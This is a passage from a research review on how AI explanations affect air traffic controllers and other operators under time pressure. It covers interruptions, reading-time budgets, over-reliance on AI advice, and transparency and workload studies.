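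| Comparing letters | 1.79 s | 6% |

Judging an explanation is probably closest to comparing letters, because both require people to remember verbal material and make decisions about it. But programming a video recorder is much simpler than controlling traffic, and nothing on the recorder changed while the students were away. A controller also has to find out what has moved, which should make returning to the task slower. The radar stays visible beside a text panel, though, so the controller can glance at it while reading.

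### Forgotten intentions in simulated air traffic control

Never returning to the task is a much bigger problem than a delay of a second or two. *Prospective memory* is remembering to do something later, such as holding an aircraft when it reaches a certain point.

In *Remembering to execute deferred tasks in simulated air traffic control*, Wilson, Farrell and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments in which participants managing a sector had to remember to resolve a conflict between aircraft later on and to hand an aircraft over to the next sector in an unusual way. Interruptions with a blank screen made participants slower to return to the conflict. Participants were more likely to fail to return to it when a second traffic control task filled the interruption than when the screen was blank, and an analysis of their response times indicated that they had really forgotten it. None of the interruptions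 affected the handovers.

Wilson, Strickland and colleagues (2019) looked at handovers more closely in *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control*. They trained 78 students and analysed the data of 70, each of whom completed 32 five-minute runs over two sessions. In each run, a message told the student to hand over one aircraft with an arrow key instead of the usual H key. In half the runs, a different sector then replaced the student's own for 27 seconds. The message came either 10 or 50 seconds before this break, and the aircraft was due either immediately after it or 40 seconds later. Students therefore had to remember the instruction for 37, 77 or 117 seconds.

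The interruption again made no detectable difference to errors, whenever it came. Students made more errors the longer they had to remember the instruction, with or without an interruption. Yet 70% of them said afterwards that the interruption had made the special handover harder than any other task. Operators' accounts of how an interruption affected them may therefore differ from its effect on their performance.

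Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may forget the conflict but not the handover because detecting conflicts is more complex, or because the handover had a more reliable cue, since the aircraft flashed when the handover was due. The second reason fits Altmann and Trafton's model. If it is correct, it could help to mark the aircraft the controller was dealing with when the explanation appeared. The mark would have to appear before the controller looks away, or the controller could not connect it with the unfinished task.

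Remembering an instruction also made students worse at other work, reducing the share of conflicts they detected from 88% to 82%. *Applying Psychological Science to Examine Prospective Memory in Simulated Air Traffic Control*, a review of such experiments, describes the same kind of decline. An explanation that ends with "check B's level again in two minutes" could therefore make the controller slightly worse at spotting other conflicts during those two minutes.

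These experiments probably exaggerate how often professionals forget. Wilson says in PsyPost's *Study shows how interruptions could screw up the prospective memory of air traffic controllers* that experts would forget deferred tasks far less often than the students did. The interruptions were also more disruptive than an explanation, because they removed the whole traffic picture.

### Fitting an explanation into 60 seconds

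*Timing the Message* (2025) describes a method for choosing when to send a message and what to put in it. The method accounts for the person's reaction time in piloting, driving and cooking tasks. A similar calculation for the controller would also have to include reading time, which varies greatly from person to person.

In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), 24 users of a tutoring system looked at explanations for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, but individual averages ranged from 0.65 to 140 seconds. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) reports that all but one user looked at the first page of an explanation for at least 5 seconds when it came with their first hint. In the online study *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), many participants spent little time on the explanations. None of these people was controlling traffic,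 so the calculation below assumes a reading speed of three words per second.

The 60 seconds already allow for the time A needs to turn. They must also leave time for the pilot to repeat the instruction over the radio and for the controller to correct any mistake.

| Step | Seconds | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the proposal | 3 | Students in Wilson and colleagues' 2019 experiment took about 3 seconds to respond to a flashing aircraft |
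| Returning to the radar after reading | 2 | Monk and colleagues' resumption lag, rounded up |
| Checking the proposal against the traffic and deciding | 15 | Assumed |
| Speaking the instruction | 5 | Assumed |
| Pilot's response | 5 | Assumed |
| **Total without reading** | **30** | |

That leaves 60 − 30 = 30 seconds for reading, enough for 90 words, but only if nothing else happens during the minute.

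| Situation | Seconds left for reading | Longest explanation that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else happens | 30 | 90 words |
| The pilot misses the first call, which costs 10 seconds (assumed) | 20 | 60 words |
| The pilot misses the call and other aircraft need 15 seconds (assumed) | 5 | 15 words |

The reasons for A's turn could read: "Turn takes A behind B. Climb would bring A too close to C. Assumes B holds level and speed." These 19 words take a little over six seconds to read, so they fit the first two situations but not the third. The last sentence alone takes two seconds and fits all three. It is also the one that lets the controller notice that B has a new clearance.

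The word limits depend most on the time needed for checking, which is also the least certain figure. If checking takes 30 seconds instead of 15, the limits fall to 45, 15 and zero words. A longer explanation may also lengthen the check, because the controller has more claims to compare with the radar. The calculation uses typical times, so a slow reader or a controller who notices the proposal late would run out of time even with an explanation within the limit.

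### The time an explanation may save

So far the calculation treats reading as purely additional work. But a controller who sees only "turn A right twenty degrees" may wonder why the system did not propose a climb, and search the radar for the reason. Bairy and Fränzle's model includes such a search, although the passenger in their car has no decision to make. For the controller, the net cost of an explanation is

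extra time = reading + returning − searching saved

Reading the three sentences and returning to the radar takes about 8 seconds. If naming the third aircraft shortens the check from 15 seconds to 5, the controller finishes about 2 seconds sooner than without an explanation. If the controller would have recognised the situation at a glance, the explanation adds the full 8 seconds. The 10-second saving is an assumption, and none of the experiments on interruptions measured anything like it. To measure it, researchers would have to compare the total time from proposal to instruction with and without explanations, since reading time alone overstates the delay.

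A shorter search can also lead the controller to miss something. A controller looking for the reason behind the turn might notice that B has started to climb. If the explanation points straight to the third aircraft, the controller may not check B, and may approve a turn that depends on B staying level.

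## How explanations change decisions made under time pressure

A controller who is short of time can check the reasons for A's proposed turn against the radar, for instance by looking at whether B is holding its level. The controller can also accept the turn because the reasons sound sensible, without checking them, or skip the reasons and decide from the proposal and the radar alone.

A controller who accepts a recommended turn may have used the explanation to check it, been persuaded by the explanation without checking, or skipped the explanation. The decision and its timing can be the same in all three cases, so experimenters deliberately include wrong recommendations. If an explanation helps people check, they should accept fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones. If it only persuades them, they should accept more of both. If they skip it, they should accept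 about as many as they would with no explanation.

People seem to examine an AI's suggestion less closely when it agrees with them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants made a decision, saw an AI suggestion and decided again. When the suggestion matched their first answer, the second decision took 54% as long as when it didn't. This saves time, but it also means that people give less scrutiny to errors they share with the AI.

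*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions explained by a large language model. The type of explanation affected how often participants followed the AI, but not how often they were right. Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, and in an exploratory analysis this difference was clearest among those who saw no explanation.

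### When checking costs less than deciding alone

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it makes checking the recommendation take less effort than solving the problem alone. In the paper's main example, an AI system reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

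Most explanations in experiments instead show which inputs most influenced the AI system's output, for example by highlighting words in a film review. The system may highlight sensible words and still misclassify the review, so the person has to read the whole text anyway. Fok and Weld call this case "plausible but wrong".

To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier research. They counted a comparison as a success if it showed *complementary performance*, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. In five comparisons, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and all five were successes. Of the other 24, 21 failed, and in the remaining three people did just as well with only the recommendation and a confidence score. The split is strikingly clean, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were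 known. Also, four of the five successes came from question-answering tasks, which have little in common with traffic control.

A rough calculation shows what the argument means for someone with a time budget. Suppose that deciding alone takes *s* seconds, checking the recommendation takes *c* seconds, and the recommendation is right with probability *p*. A person who checks first, and solves the problem only if the check fails, needs on average

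c + (1 − p)s

seconds. This is less than *s* only if *c* < *ps*. If a controller needs 20 seconds to work out a conflict and the system is right nine times in ten, checking saves time on average as long as it takes less than 18 seconds.

The average obscures the case that matters most for safety, when the recommendation is wrong. The controller then needs *c* + *s* seconds to check the recommendation and then solve the conflict another way. In the invented case, the 60-second budget leaves about 45 seconds for reading, checking and deciding if nothing else happens. That is enough for a 15-second check followed by 20 seconds of working out another solution. If the pilot misses the first call and other aircraft need attention, only 20 seconds remain, so the controller can check the recommendation or solve the conflict, but not both. An explanation may be of little use at that point unless checking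 it takes only a second or two.

The time needed for checking also depends on the question. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. A path to one exit shows that a person can reach it, but not that the other two are further away. They conjecture that the explanation would help only if it included the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, the controller can check from one line on the radar that the turn takes A behind B. Checking that no better manoeuvre exists takes much longer, but the controller mainly needs to know that the turn is safe.

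### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

The most detailed experiments on timing come from Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Paid online volunteers in the United States prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Of the two correct medicines, the one that accounted for more of the symptoms scored 1 and the other scored 0.5. Wrong medicines scored 0.

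The AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its average score was 0.70. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, that pointed to the medicine. Participants could verify this by looking up a couple of rules instead of working through all of them. The check showed whether the medicine was correct, but not whether it was the best one.

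Swaroop and colleagues compared four conditions: no help, a recommendation and explanation shown with the puzzle, the same help shown only after a first answer, and a random mix of these. Help shown after a first answer still counts as help during the task, because participants could change their answer. Time pressure came from a countdown for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, with 20 seconds to reconsider after late help. Participants could keep working on a puzzle after its countdown ended.

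In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers. Over-reliance on early help rose from 51% to 56% under time pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison was flawed because people who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were removed. The second experiment therefore gave 316 other people a single 20-minute block, either with timers throughout or without any.

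| Help from the AI system | Average score, no timers → timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers → timers | Over-reliance, no timers → timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Over-reliance here is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants ended up agreeing with, including some they might have chosen unaided. Without timers, the three kinds of help did not differ reliably on any measure. With timers, people who saw the help at once were 14 seconds faster than those who answered first, but they over-relied more. The two groups' average scores were about the same.

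These results favour immediate help for someone sorting through many small cases. For a controller, one accepted error can outweigh many seconds saved elsewhere, but the 14 seconds are nearly a quarter of the time when only 60 seconds are available. Asking a controller to commit to a solution before seeing the AI system's proposal might reduce over-reliance but still be unsafe in the most urgent conflicts.

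The same experiment partly tests the argument about the effort of checking explanations. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two halves by how much they over-relied on the AI. The half that over-relied less scored higher than both the AI system and the people without help, even with timers. The other half did not, although they had the same explanations. Explanations that are easy to check therefore make complementary performance possible, but people still have to check them.

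Splitting people by how many bad recommendations they accept partly guarantees that one group will score better. Swaroop and colleagues therefore grouped participants by their behavior in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten, and the pattern largely held. In a further exploratory result, on hard puzzles under time pressure, people who tended to over-rely on the AI scored 70% when help came after their own answer and 55% when it came immediately. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with immediate help.

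No group received recommendations without explanations, so the experiments can't show what effect the explanations had. The puzzles were also new to everyone and displayed all the necessary information. Experienced controllers might recognise a conflict within a second or two, in which case giving a first answer would take them much less than 14 seconds.

### Where in the decision the time runs short

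In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people had to study a problem before their first answer and how long they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. People with more time to reconsider were more likely to follow the AI. The effect of the initial study time depended on the task.

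In Cao's experiment, less time made people rely on the AI less, which looks like the opposite of what Swaroop and colleagues found. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) offer a way to reconcile such results. They compare Cao's experiment with one by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people saw the AI's prediction first and moved further from wrong predictions when they had more time. In both experiments, hurried people seem to have stayed close to whatever came first, which was their own answer in Cao's and the AI's prediction in Rastogi's. Psychologists call this *anchoring*.

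If anchoring is the explanation, delaying the advice makes it easier to resist when it is wrong, but also makes correct advice harder to use. A controller who has already settled on a climb for A may not have time to reconsider when the AI system points out the third aircraft above.

The timing of AI advice may matter less in other tasks. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* reports an online experiment on spotting deepfakes, in which participants received AI advice either while deciding or after making a first judgement. The advice improved detection, but its timing made no difference to performance.

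People's impressions of an explanation also depend on whether it comes before or after the AI's output. In *When to Explain?*, Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) showed 303 people explanations before the output, after it, or both. The AI system's performance was either biased or unbiased. Explanations beforehand seemed most valuable with the biased system, and explanations afterwards with the unbiased one. With either system, people who received both tended to rate their trust as better calibrated, although some found the content redundant.

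These results concern perceived trust, understanding and satisfaction. They don't show that anyone made better decisions, and the study didn't put participants under time pressure. The advice they suggest is also hard to apply, because a designer who knew when the system would be biased would fix it. Still, they give some support for explaining known weaknesses in advance, which takes none of a controller's time during the conflict.

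### Does time pressure cause over-reliance?

Relying more on an AI system under time pressure can be reasonable. In the alien experiment, people without help scored 0.51 with timers, well below the system's 0.70, so accepting more recommendations was partly sensible. Fok and Weld define reliance as appropriate when people can expect the AI to do better than they would, even if it later turns out to have been wrong. The important question is whether hurried people also get worse at recognising wrong recommendations.

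Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, studied 129 online participants in the United States to test how time pressure affects reliance on automation. Participants saw 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each and said whether both photographs showed the same person. They then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and gave a final answer while the faces stayed hidden. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time, and it gave no explanations.

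The system's help raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, and the gain was largest after the shortest viewing time. Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of the 2-second trials and 14.8% of the 10-second trials. Hua and colleagues point out that this difference doesn't necessarily mean participants deferred more to the system after the shorter viewing time. People who had seen the faces only briefly made more mistakes at first, so they disagreed more often with an accurate system and had more reason to change their answers.

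When the system was wrong, its advice reduced accuracy at every viewing time. The relative drop was 44.4% after 2 seconds, 45.3% after 5 and 31.1% after 10, but the differences between these drops were not statistically reliable. The system made only two errors in each condition, too few to rule out an effect of time pressure.

Participants could not check the system's answer because the faces had disappeared, and they seem to have used their own confidence instead. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer in 33% of the trials where they had been guessing and 6.7% of those where they had felt sure. When it was right, the figures were almost the same, at 30% and 6.7%. A controller can look at the radar again, so the experiment is most relevant to recommendations based on information that the operator cannot see.

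*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 17 participants watched a dark landscape from a drone in virtual reality and had 2.5 seconds to classify each object as a target or not. An AI system showed its judgement in red or blue. In some blocks the colour appeared at once and was right 78% of the time, and in others it appeared about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later and was right 90% of the time. When the colour was wrong, participants classified 50.2% of objects correctly with the instant system and 61.1% with the delayed one.

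Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice produces "blind compliance", while a delay lets people form their own view first. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the delayed system was also more accurate. Some participants may also have answered before the delayed colour appeared, in which case it could not have misled them. The experiment does show that incorrect advice can do serious harm to decisions made in a couple of seconds. When the instant colour was correct, participants were right about 87% of the time.

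Neither of these experiments included explanations, but the master's thesis *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations* (Greinecker, 2025) combined them with a time limit. In its online study, 239 people searched crowded pictures for the cartoon character Waldo, with an AI system suggesting whether he was there. Some saw only the suggestion, and others also saw a confidence value, highlighted areas of the picture, or both. Half of each person's decisions had a time limit.

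Time pressure made people less accurate and more likely to follow the system's suggestion. The highlights made people faster and also more likely to follow the suggestion, but not more accurate. They increased compliance mainly when the suggestion was correct that Waldo was there and when it was wrong that he wasn't.

The argument about the effort of checking can account for this pattern. If the system highlights Waldo, a glance is enough to confirm that he is in the picture. If its answer is that he isn't there, no highlight can prove it, and the person has to search the whole picture. People seem to have accepted the explanation anyway. A controller would face the same difference, because one look can confirm that "a climb brings A too close to C", but confirming that "the turn causes no new conflicts" requires looking at every aircraft nearby.

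### Reliance when several tasks compete

Operators are often short of time because they have several tasks to do rather than because of a countdown. Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025), in *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, had 30 participants carry out several tasks in a simulated drone control station. An explainable AI system helped with one of them, and its explanations gave only basic perceptual information. Each participant worked at low, medium and high workload, with the AI-supported task given either high or low priority, which made six conditions.

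Under higher workload, participants performed worse on the AI-supported task and relied more on the AI system, especially when the task had low priority. Alami and colleagues regard some of this reliance as a proper way to shed work, but it also meant that participants verified fewer of the system's alerts. Many of the alerts were false, and checking them would have caught these errors.

How much people used the explanations depended only on the task's priority and did not change reliably with workload, so it would be wrong to assume that busy people stop opening them. They may still open explanations but do less with what they find, although the experiment did not test this directly. The effect of priority fits the SEEV model of attention, in which a task's value helps determine how much attention it gets.

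The task resembles operators' work more closely than puzzles or photographs do, but it differs from the controller's task because an alert reports a possible problem, while a recommendation proposes an action. Alami's dissertation, *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments* (2024), reports that training reduced blind reliance on AI recommendations. Practice with real-time explanations improved performance and trust calibration as much as conventional guided training did.

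### Experts with a clock running

Most evidence from people making decisions in their own profession comes from medicine. Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians on 12 narrated cases based on real injured children. The clinicians had to decide, among other things, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Each narration took about 90 seconds, and the clinicians had 30 more seconds to finish. They worked with no AI support, with a display that summarised the patient's condition, or with the same summary plus recommendations that appeared when the narration ended.

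The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70), although a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not reliably improve decisions. Neither kind of support slowed the clinicians.

In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinicians had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. When clinicians had a wrong answer and then saw a correct recommendation, they changed their answer in 15 of 66 cases. When they had a correct answer and saw a wrong recommendation, they changed their answer in 2 of 31. These numbers are small, but they suggest the clinicians were checking the advice and not just obeying it. Twelve clinicians said they ignored the recommendations altogether.

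The summary served as a kind of explanation, since it showed the findings relevant to the recommendation. One physician in an earlier interview valued it as a way to "peek under the hood of the model". But no one received recommendations without the summary, so the benefit may have come from the recommendations alone. The clinicians' early decisions are perhaps more relevant to timing, because an AI system that waits until it has all the facts may explain its recommendation after the person has already decided.

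*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found clearer signs of over-reliance among 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system that showed its own estimate, the cells it had detected and comparable examples. Half of the images in each round had a 10-second countdown.

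Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far an expert moved from the original estimate towards the AI's:

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

Experts' average reliance on the AI system rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. On this scale, an expert who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The AI system improved the estimates overall, but in 38 of 560 cases it led an expert from the correct side of a 25% diagnostic threshold to the wrong one.

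There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without it. The experts' final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but Rosbach and colleagues treated this difference as descriptive because there were so few cases. The explanations did not prevent the reversals, and checking them would have taken a lot of work, because confirming a percentage means judging hundreds of cells. The experiment had no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether they helped or hurt.

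More experienced pathologists relied on the system less. Across four bands of experience, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up, on a scale from 0 to 1. Experience may help controllers in the same way, but they have to check recommendations while traffic is moving, and pathologists judge a still image.

Mistakes also have much greater consequences at work than in an experiment, but higher stakes may not make people more careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide, yet tended to accept more wrong advice from the AI. This was only a trend, and the participants were not operators, but it suggests that people who take longer over an important decision don't necessarily spend the extra time checking the advice.

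## Whether reasons shown during the task raise workload

Showing reasons during the task raises *workload*, the overall effort a task takes, only if reading them takes more effort than they save. Reading reasons uses working memory, so load theory suggests that showing more of them should make an operator's job harder. Reasons can also save effort, for example when a controller no longer has to search the radar.

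Showing reasons during the task does not raise workload in most simulator experiments. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work and found higher workload in only two. The experiments compared displays that gave more or less information about an automated system. They did not compare reasons given during the task with the same reasons given afterwards, so they can show whether displaying reasons during a task adds workload, but not what an operator gains by waiting for them.

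### Three levels of transparency

Eight of the 17 experiments used a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It aims to support *situation awareness*, which is an operator's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. The model has three levels, shown here for the proposed turn of aircraft A:

- **Level 1, what the system is doing:** "Turn A right twenty degrees to pass behind B."
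- **Level 2, why:** "A climb would bring A too close to C."
- **Level 3, what it predicts:** "If B holds its level and speed, A will pass six miles behind it." This level often includes how uncertain the prediction is.

Experimenters usually add each level to the ones below it, so a Level 3 display contains more information than a Level 1 display, and also a different kind. Comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. Researchers also interpret the levels differently, which makes their results harder to compare.

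### How researchers measure workload and awareness

The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a run, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also go through all 15 possible pairs of these scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The score is

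workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

where *r* is the rating on a scale and *w* is how often the participant chose that scale. Some researchers simply average the six ratings. In that case, if time pressure rises by 30 points and nothing else changes, the score rises by only 5.

The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers freeze the simulation, hide the display and ask the operator questions. They might ask a controller what level aircraft B is at, whether the turn resolves the conflict, and where the third aircraft will be in a minute.

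| Measure | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Ratings after a run | Short peaks of effort that the participant has forgotten or averaged out |
| Ratings during the task | One number every 30 seconds or after each decision | The source of the effort; giving the rating is also a small interruption |
| Second task | Speed or accuracy on another task | Effort that does not compete with the second task |
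| Eye tracking | Where people look, for how long, and how wide their pupils are | Why they look; pupils also react to light |
| SAGAT | Answers while the simulation is frozen | Knowledge that people would normally look up instead of remembering |
| Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) | People's ratings of their own awareness | Mistakes they do not know they are making |

The two awareness measures can give different results. In one reviewed experiment, participants managed a team of crewed and uncrewed helicopters. They scored higher on SAGAT with a more transparent display, but their SART ratings did not change. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure how confident people are in their awareness rather than the awareness itself.

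### Where workload rose, and where it did not

Both increases in workload in the review involved more to read or look at. In one experiment, participants supervised a simple robot and took over when it left its track. They gave higher NASA-TLX ratings when the robot's messages were longer, mainly on the physical demand scale. The researchers thought participants may have experienced the extra reading as physical effort. The longer messages improved neither awareness nor performance.

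In the other study, participants monitored a robotic member of an infantry squad. When the display had more symbols, they looked at it for longer, understood the situation better and were better at predicting what would happen. The longer looks suggest that they were processing more information, but don't show that the work felt harder or left less capacity for other tasks.

In six of the experiments, participants judged proposals from an automated system, the task closest to what an operator does with a recommendation. None found a change in workload. Three found that people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones when the display was more transparent. Responses were faster in two experiments and slower in another, and in a fourth response speed did not differ.

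In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and an AI system proposed two plans for each mission. Every participant worked at three levels of transparency. More transparency improved their choices without raising their workload. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), participants defended a base in a similar task and also made better choices with more transparency.

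Most of these participants were not operators. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other laypeople, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Van de Merwe and colleagues count four experiments with experts, but two of those used ordinary car drivers. The others are one experiment with airline pilots and one paper on reactor operators.

### Lower workload in a task with uncrewed vehicles

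Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since tested transparency repeatedly with one task, in which students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. The students compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, weigh these by importance, and adjust them for rain, traffic and other conditions on the route. An automated adviser recommends a vehicle and is wrong in about one mission in five. With high transparency, bar charts show the score the adviser calculated for each vehicle and which conditions it took into account.

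*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled the group's experiments. High transparency led to faster correct decisions and lower perceived workload. It also made students better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but only because they accepted more of the right ones. They did not reject more of the wrong ones, and they became more inclined to agree with the adviser in general.

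The workload result comes from five experiments and is clearer in some than in others. In the most recent, 88 students rated their workload after every mission, and the difference between the displays was just short of statistical significance. But *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), from the same group, again reports lower workload and faster, more accurate decisions with high transparency.

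Part of the benefit might come from the recommendation, so Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, varied recommendations and extra information separately. They gave 142 students no extra information, the calculated scores, or the scores and the steps behind them. Each student did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. More information led to faster decisions and lower workload, but it reliably improved accuracy only when there was also a recommendation. However, students were worse at noticing errors in the displayed information when they received recommendations.

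*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, by Tatasciore and Loft, describes an experiment in which participants had either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, they reported more workload and used the advice less accurately. Transparency improved accuracy, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter time limit.

These experiments replicate one result fairly strongly, but they all come from one group using one task. The students also handled one mission at a time and had nothing else to watch, so reading the charts could not make them miss anything else.

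### Navigators, reactor operators and pilots

Fewer experiments have tested professional operators, but those that did used more realistic tasks. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes an experiment in which 34 navigators supervised an automated system for avoiding collisions at sea. Van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work before developing the display layout with five. Transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their workload.

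The results from nuclear control rooms depend on where the information appears. Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scale simulators. The first two concerned automatic devices that control single components, such as a valve. The transparent version showed each device's activity next to the component on the normal plant display, and added spoken messages and some detailed displays. With this version, operators found the task less complex, responded faster to disturbances and detected more of them. Their situation awareness, measured by SART, improved only in the second experiment, where the messages gave the reason for a failure as well as what had failed.

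In the third experiment, automation ran a whole start-up procedure while the operators supervised it. Separate displays listed its past, current and planned actions. With these displays, the operators detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked less information than without them. This harm did not show in their workload ratings, which were no higher, and they reported no better awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not fully monitor both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention.

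An experiment with pilots appears to contradict the finding that transparency doesn't raise workload. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 US Army aviators do four cockpit-like tasks at once: watching warning lights, tracking a target, answering radio calls and managing fuel. Automation could take over a task when the estimated workload became too high. In half the ten-minute runs, an extra panel showed this estimate and the thresholds for taking over.

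Vogl and colleagues conclude from a combined analysis of ten measures that the panel increased workload. The effect came from two performance scores, for multitasking efficiency and for responses to the warning lights, which they describe as worse with the panel. The aviators' own workload ratings on the NASA-TLX averaged 61.0 with the panel and 61.4 without it. Their ratings during the task, pupil measurements and heart activity also showed no reliable difference.

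The averages that Vogl and colleagues print show the opposite. Multitasking efficiency is about 0.80 with the panel and 0.63 without it, and the warning-light score is also slightly better with the panel. Vogl and colleagues also write that aviators predicted events better without the panel, but the average SAGAT scores for prediction are about 0.63 with it and 0.29 without it. Unless the printed averages are wrong, the experiment is not evidence that transparency raises workload. It is probably safer to rely on the aviators' ratings, which agree with most earlier experiments.

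### Explanations before or after a car acts

Research on automated driving comes closer to the question of timing, because some of it compares explanations given before and after the car acts. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) summarise several of these studies in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*. Haspiel and colleagues found that drivers preferred getting an explanation just before the car acted rather than afterwards. Koo and colleagues found that continuous explanations could overload drivers of partly automated cars and distract them from driving. In a study by Kim and colleagues on real roads, passengers wanted explanations in risky traffic but not all the time.

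Du and colleagues also compared explanations given before the car acted with explanations given afterwards, and measured mental workload, trust and anxiety. The review by Van de Merwe and colleagues includes this experiment. Neither of the two experiments with higher workload concerned driving, so Du's was not one of them.

Overall, this research supports giving a brief explanation before the car does something unexpected. But drivers and passengers are poor proxies for operators. In these studies the car usually decided and acted by itself, so people did not have to judge a recommendation in a limited time. People may prefer early explanations simply because surprises are unpleasant. Passengers have no other task that reading could disrupt, and most drivers have no professional training in supervising automation.

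"After" also means something different in driving than in a debrief. A driver who is told why the car braked a few seconds after it happens is still in traffic and may need to act again, whereas an operator in a debrief can study a replay with no traffic to handle. The finding that drivers prefer early explanations therefore doesn't count against debriefs.

### Why measured workload often stays flat

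Some participants probably ignored the extra information, but this can't explain the overall pattern, because the information changed what people did. The people monitoring the squad robot looked at the display for longer when it showed more, and the Australian students decided faster and accepted more correct recommendations.

Easy scenarios may explain part of the pattern. Choosing between two vehicles with no other work leaves more time to read than an air traffic controller often has. But the reactor operators worked in full-scale simulators and the aviators did four tasks at once, and neither group reported more workload with the extra information. Their sessions still may not have included a moment like the one in the invented case, when a recommendation appears while the controller is talking to another pilot.

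The measures can detect some changes in workload. Participants reported more workload when they had 12 seconds instead of 25, and *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* reports higher ratings when a wrong decision would cost more money. However, both changes affected whole decisions, whereas reading an explanation may take only a few seconds of a long run.

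Suppose that an operator's effort is 60 on a scale of 100 throughout a ten-minute run, except for 15 seconds of reading, when it jumps to 90. If the final rating reflects the average, it rises by

30 × 15/600 = 0.75 points.

In Vogl and colleagues' experiment, NASA-TLX scores typically differed between aviators by nine or ten points, so an experiment of that size would probably not detect such a change. The controller could still miss a call during those 15 seconds.

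Ratings of effort also don't show where attention went. With the extra panel, the aviators looked back at the tracking task about a fifth less often, although they did not report working harder. The reactor operators in the third experiment missed more deviations with no change in workload. In both cases, people may have looked less at something else to take in the new information.

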